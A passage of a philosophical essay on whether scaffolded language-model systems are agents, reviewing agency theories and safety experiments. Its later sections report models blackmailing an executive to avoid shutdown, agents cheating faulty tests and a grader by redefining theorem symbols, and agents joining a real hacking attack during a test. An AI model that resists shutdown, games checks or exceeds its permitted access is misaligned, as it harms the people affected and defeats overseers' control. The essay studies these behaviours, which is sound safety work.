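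Finally, the scaffold may save a note, such as "Complained on 12 March, reply due Friday", which a new run reads on Friday to continue the task. The note adds a kind of persistence that anybody can inspect and edit. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the network to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide him. He can still act, so keeping one's memory on paper doesn't rule out agency. But a note preserves a goal only if the run that reads it resumes pursuing that goal.

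### Can the whole system be an agent?

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that a scaffolded system could be an agent, although they judged that none yet was. They define an agent as a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, what it can do, and what it has learned and can still draw on. Its actions change all three, and in the process it forms goals that nobody gave it.

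Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining the designs of two systems and letting the result adapt its own tools. The first, Coscientist, is a chemistry program built on GPT-4 that could search the web, read manuals, run code and operate laboratory equipment. It had only those four tools and kept no memory from one experiment to the next. The second, the "generative agents" of Park and colleagues, had memory but operated only in a simulated village. Each agent kept a record of its experiences, drew conclusions from it and planned its day. When one invited others to a Valentine's party, those who accepted changed their plans. Combining the two designs no longer sounds far-fetched, because many coding agents now keep notes and write small programs for their own later use.

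A personal history of this kind matters for deciding whether a system is an individual, but it matters less for deciding whether the system is dangerous. If Coscientist made something poisonous, the substance would be just as harmful if the system kept no record of the experiment.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, and they don't think scaffolds change this. They belong to a tradition that explains minds by starting from living bodies, and they set three conditions:

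1. *Individuality.* The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. *Normativity.* Its own survival makes some things good for it and others bad.
3. *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them by those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and chemistry, which make sugar good for it and poisons bad, and it moves towards sugar and away from poisons. When a nurse moves a hospital patient, the patient benefits, but the movement is not his action because he is not its source.

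They argue that a language model fails the first condition because people build and maintain it, and the second because its standards of success come from its developers. Answering badly does not make it deteriorate. They partly concede the third condition, because a bare model only reacts to prompts, but in a scaffold its outputs shape its later inputs, so more of what happens originates with the model. They still call the result an automaton, meaning that its operations are structured like purposeful behaviour but it has no purpose of its own.

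This is a coherent account of what living agents have in common, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a system could plan to empty the shop's bank account without ever having repaired itself. A planner that secured its own electricity, computers and copies would come much closer to sustaining itself, but by the time it met the first condition, it would be too late to start worrying. Barandiaran and Almendros do not offer their view as reassurance, and they criticise people who infer from "mere statistics" that the systems have little real power.

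Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single yes or no. He scores systems on five dimensions, which can come apart:

- goal-directedness, or seeking certain states in many situations and despite disturbance;
- autonomy, or getting going without someone else's prompting, and relying on what it has learned;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to what is useful later;
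- intentionality, or acting for reasons that the system can reflect on.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also recommends thinking in several dimensions instead of hunting for one definition.

The mail tool raises the assistant's efficacy. On Dung's scale, an assistant that only writes drafts has none, because a person has to do everything else. The loop raises its autonomy, because the assistant keeps going without a new message from Marta. But neither improves its planning or its responsiveness to reasons, which depend mainly on the network and its training. Something can also be an agent with low efficacy. Dung's example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving the eyes but has goals, plans and reasons like anyone else.

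Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. By this standard, even a base model has the goal of predicting text accurately. But the risk arguments depend on goals that a system acts to protect, and a base model does nothing to protect this one.

If agency comes in degrees, perhaps regulators could measure it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose treating agency as a property of the system, separate from intelligence, with three parts: preference rigidity (how far the system keeps the same preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it gets without asking anyone), and goal persistence (how hard it tries to get around obstacles). They would train simple classifiers to read each property from the network's activity, then raise or lower that activity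 with "agency sliders". Regulators could cap the settings for risky uses, and insurers could charge more for higher ones.

They offer a plan but no experiments. Their method examines only the network, but some of what they want to measure is outside it. If Marta's assistant pursues the £40 for three weeks because of a line in its notes, deleting that line might do more than turning down "persistence" in the network. It is also uncertain whether a classifier's reading is related to what the system does next, since Kwon found models that represented what a user wanted but ignored it. Testing the whole system against obstacles would be cruder but more direct.

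### Goals in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that scaffolded systems are safer than the alternatives because their goals, beliefs and plans are stored in notes and prompts as sentences that people can read. Their arguments require only that the system behave as if it had beliefs and desires, not that it really have them.

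They compare this with older reinforcement learning, in which developers had to express a goal as a formula. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over. Developers can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model encodes enough about the world that the agent won't flip it instead. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. They argue that a language agent would understand that keys are only for opening chests.

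They estimate how much this should reduce Carlsmith's probability of disaster. For a world that has built artificial general intelligence, they take his figures to imply

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The factors are the probabilities of his last four premises, from the difficulty of building safe systems to the final catastrophe. If language agents make the first and third ten times less likely and halve the second, the result is

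0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%

With more modest reductions, it is about 1.9%.

All these reductions depend on the goal in the text being the goal that drives the system. If there is a one-in-five chance that it isn't, and the risk in that case stays at 10%, the total risk is 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2%, forty times the lower figure of 0.05%.

The trained weights may also contain goals, which is the obvious reason to doubt the assumption. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model with secret goals, which might plan a Valentine's party in a way that serves those goals. They reply that the model receives no information that its outputs steer an agent, so it would have no basis for choosing outputs that steer one. It also keeps no memory between calls, so it would have to store its scheme in the agent's notes, where people could read it.

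That reply fits the agents of 2023 better than today's. A scaffold now usually lists the tools in the model's input, and developers train models on whole tasks with those tools, so the model can learn what its outputs do. A scheme also doesn't always need notes, because if training has biased the weights towards some result, every call to the model has the same bias.

The bias can be harmless. In the grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, the model sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to open, even though its instructions gave it a clear goal. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's online version raised a related doubt about how much of anyone's real beliefs and desires fits into text. Still, written plans are easier to check than weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a second model grade each plan before the system acts, which does not require the plan to include everything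 that influences the system's behavior.

### The refund email, test by test

The same email came from a base model continuing a story, from an assistant drafting for Marta, and from an assistant with access to her account. The table shows how the tests apply to each case.

| Test | (a) Story | (b) Draft | (c) Sent from her account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "Why?" ask for the system's reason? | No, only Marta the character has one | Perhaps, for drafting | Perhaps, for asking the shop to pay |
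| Did training favour outputs for their results? | No | Only for how well people rated the reply | Yes, if developers trained it on whole tasks |
| Does it treat its words as choices and not as evidence? | No | It often recognises them, but may still believe its own guesses | The same, and old notes make it harder |
| Does some inner state work like an intention? | At most, a plan for the next few words | The same, plus any plan it writes down | A written plan can guide many steps |
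| Does it know what it is doing without observing it? | No evidence that it does | It keeps some record of what it was about to write | The same, but it has to read the result to learn that the email arrived |
| Does it change course when a step stops working? | No, the story goes on | Only if Marta brings back the shop's answer | Yes, if it turns to the form, or stops once the money arrives |
| Does it affect the shop unaided? | No | No | Yes |

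Case (a) is a prediction, and case (b) is at most drafting an email. In case (c), we can fairly say that the scaffolded system asks the shop for a refund, as long as it would have tried something else if the email had been useless. If it would have sent the email anyway, it is more like a holiday auto-reply.

This also explains how adding a mail program can seem to turn a forecast into an action. If the drafting assistant picks its words to suit what Marta wants, it is already acting in a small way. The mail program lets us describe that same action by its results, as with the woman at the light switch. The loop then brings back the shop's reply, and the system's response can show whether it was pursuing the refund.

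### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known evidence about what such systems will do comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version it also had instructions to promote American competitiveness, which clashed with the company's new plans. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

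When the researchers removed both the clash of goals and the threat of replacement, no model misbehaved. The threat alone led many models to blackmail, and in another scenario the clash alone led many to leak secret documents. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail but did not end it. So the models' conduct depended on the stakes, as it would if they were protecting something.

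A good storyteller's output would also depend on the details in the emails. They combine a threat, a secret and a deadline, and a reader of thrillers would expect blackmail to follow. Anthropic acknowledged that putting so much convenient material together may have pushed the models towards using it. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that it was knowingly playing along with a fiction, but doesn't rule out imitation, because a character in a thriller would also behave better if he thought he was being watched.

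*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" more generally, though it does not conclude that the danger is imaginary. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers who badly wanted to talk to apes treated striking anecdotes as evidence of language, until a closer look at the recordings of one chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that he was largely copying and responding to his teachers. The paper argues that studies of scheming have the same weaknesses: they rely too much on anecdotes, use too few control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and tend to describe outputs in terms of wants and intentions.

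The complaint about controls applies only in part to the blackmail experiments, which did vary the threat and the goal. It applies more strongly to the inference from "the model blackmailed" to "the model wanted to survive". A better experiment would keep the thriller plot but make blackmail useless for survival. For example, the emails could make clear that the executive has no power to stop the shutdown. A system that blackmails in order to survive would then not blackmail him, but one that is finishing the story might do so anyway.

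Anthropic has since reported that its Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards do not blackmail anyone in this test. The earlier rates therefore do not apply to all language models, and training can remove the behaviour. It is less clear what the models learned instead. The scenario has been well known since 2025, and a model may have learned to recognise it, in which case its behaviour in the test would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

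### Cheating after a teammate's success

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) bears more directly on whether agents copy or choose. It reports a larger set of experiments, also with invented tasks: 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

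When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could open a record of each other's work. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the code, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated after seeing a record of an accepted cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the record cheated.

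This result is consistent with means-end choice, although at first it looks more like copying. If the agents cheated to get their work accepted, news of a rejection should have taken away their reason, much as removing the door took away most of the reason to fetch a key. But agents could run the visible tests themselves, and the cheat still passed them, so an agent that was trying to pass the tests rather than win approval had as much reason to cheat as before. The label also had a larger effect than the headline result suggests, since the share of agents that held back rose from 4% to 32% after the audit.

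Agents with nothing to copy are more informative. Vaid gave some lone agents an empty record and one extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 who had an empty record without the sentence. They had learned what would count as success and worked out for themselves how to achieve it. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, although none of the teammates' code contained a cheat. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated after seeing an example wrote original code.

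Agents cheated less after a teammate warned them about the faulty test and the rule. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Neither copying nor a plain wish to pass the tests explains this drop, since the warnings left the tests unchanged. A message from the cheater recommending the trick made no difference. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, as it does for people who drop litter where others have. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as grounds for cheating. Activity inside a small Llama model was consistent with this, as the accepted cheat looked more like explicit permission than an unlabelled one did, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

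Most likely, the agents were both copying a teammate and trying to pass the tests. The teammate's code gave them a method, and its acceptance weakened a rule that would otherwise have stopped them from using it. To separate the two motives, one could tell agents that hidden tests decide which work counts, so that the cheat passes the visible tests but achieves nothing. Agents that cheat to succeed should then stop, while agents that only copy should continue.

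The disposition was also short-lived. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The tendency seems to have depended mostly on the text of the conversation, as we would expect on the character view.

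The behavior was not universal either. In 84 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. The findings are a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because every agent's plain-English instructions included the rule. Their proposal to have a second model check the work did better, since the reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it.

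In most of his experiments, Vaid decided which record each agent got, so a prior inclination to cheat cannot explain the difference between the groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the possibility of such an inclination in OpenAI agents that shared exploits, since an agent would probably not have found their message board unless it was already exploring how to cheat.

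In a run at DeepMind, one agent found a way to cheat an automatic grader and others copied it. Import AI (2026) reports that 100 agents were working together on 71 open problems in mathematics and had solved 37 when one of them discovered a flaw in the grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agent had submitted an expression with nested brackets, which broke the checker, so it gave the expression a name and submitted the name instead. It then found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its wording.

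That agent had no example to follow, and it adjusted each step according to whether the previous one had worked. It is hard to describe this without saying that the agent was looking for something that would get past the grader. Many of the others came across the fraudulent proofs in a shared library while looking for good techniques. Even so, DeepMind reports that some held back at first and gave in under competitive pressure, which would be strange if they were only copying. The share that cheated, 14%, is far below Vaid's 94%, though the tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison.

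### Harm done in character

Suppose, though, that agents cheat or blackmail only because they are imitating characters who would do so in their position. So far, they have blackmailed only imaginary executives and cheated only on faulty tests.

In 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents were looking for ways to beat the test. Many recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most of those carried on.

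The attack on Hugging Face would have been just as severe if the agents had been role-playing hackers. They also lacked the excuse of an actor whose prop sword had been secretly swapped for a real one, because their own output identified the target as real. That output may not have reflected any understanding, but it did not stop the agents, and the absence of a mind behind the role would not have made Hugging Face any safer.

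So the arguments that depend only on harmful conduct still hold. A system playing a role can steal, deceive or break into computers, its tools give those acts real effects, and other agents can copy them. The argument about shutdown also holds, in a limited form. An agent playing a determined employee may treat the off switch as one more obstacle for as long as the role lasts, which is close enough to planning for Carlsmith's argument to apply.

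The argument from instrumental convergence is weakened more, because an imitator would seek power when characters like the one it is playing would seek it, not whenever power is useful. It might still seek power often, since many stories about AI end with a machine taking over. We would also have less reason to expect separate runs to work patiently towards one hidden aim, unless the role called for it.

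The attack on Hugging Face included behaviour that fits both accounts. Agents that had seen forbidden answers, and others near the end of their runs, volunteered or were recruited for experiments that would ruin their own chances but help the group. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Heroes in fiction do this, and so would a planner that valued the group's success and saw its own survival only as a means to it. Either way, a test for self-preservation in single agents would have missed what made the group dangerous.

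The difference matters most for how to stop such a system. Changing the text may be enough to stop an agent that is following a role, as two warnings were almost enough in Vaid's experiment. But an agent that is pursuing a result has a reason to look for another route when a warning blocks one. After warning Marta's assistant not to threaten the shop, we would therefore need to check both whether the threats stop and whether it starts posting false reviews.
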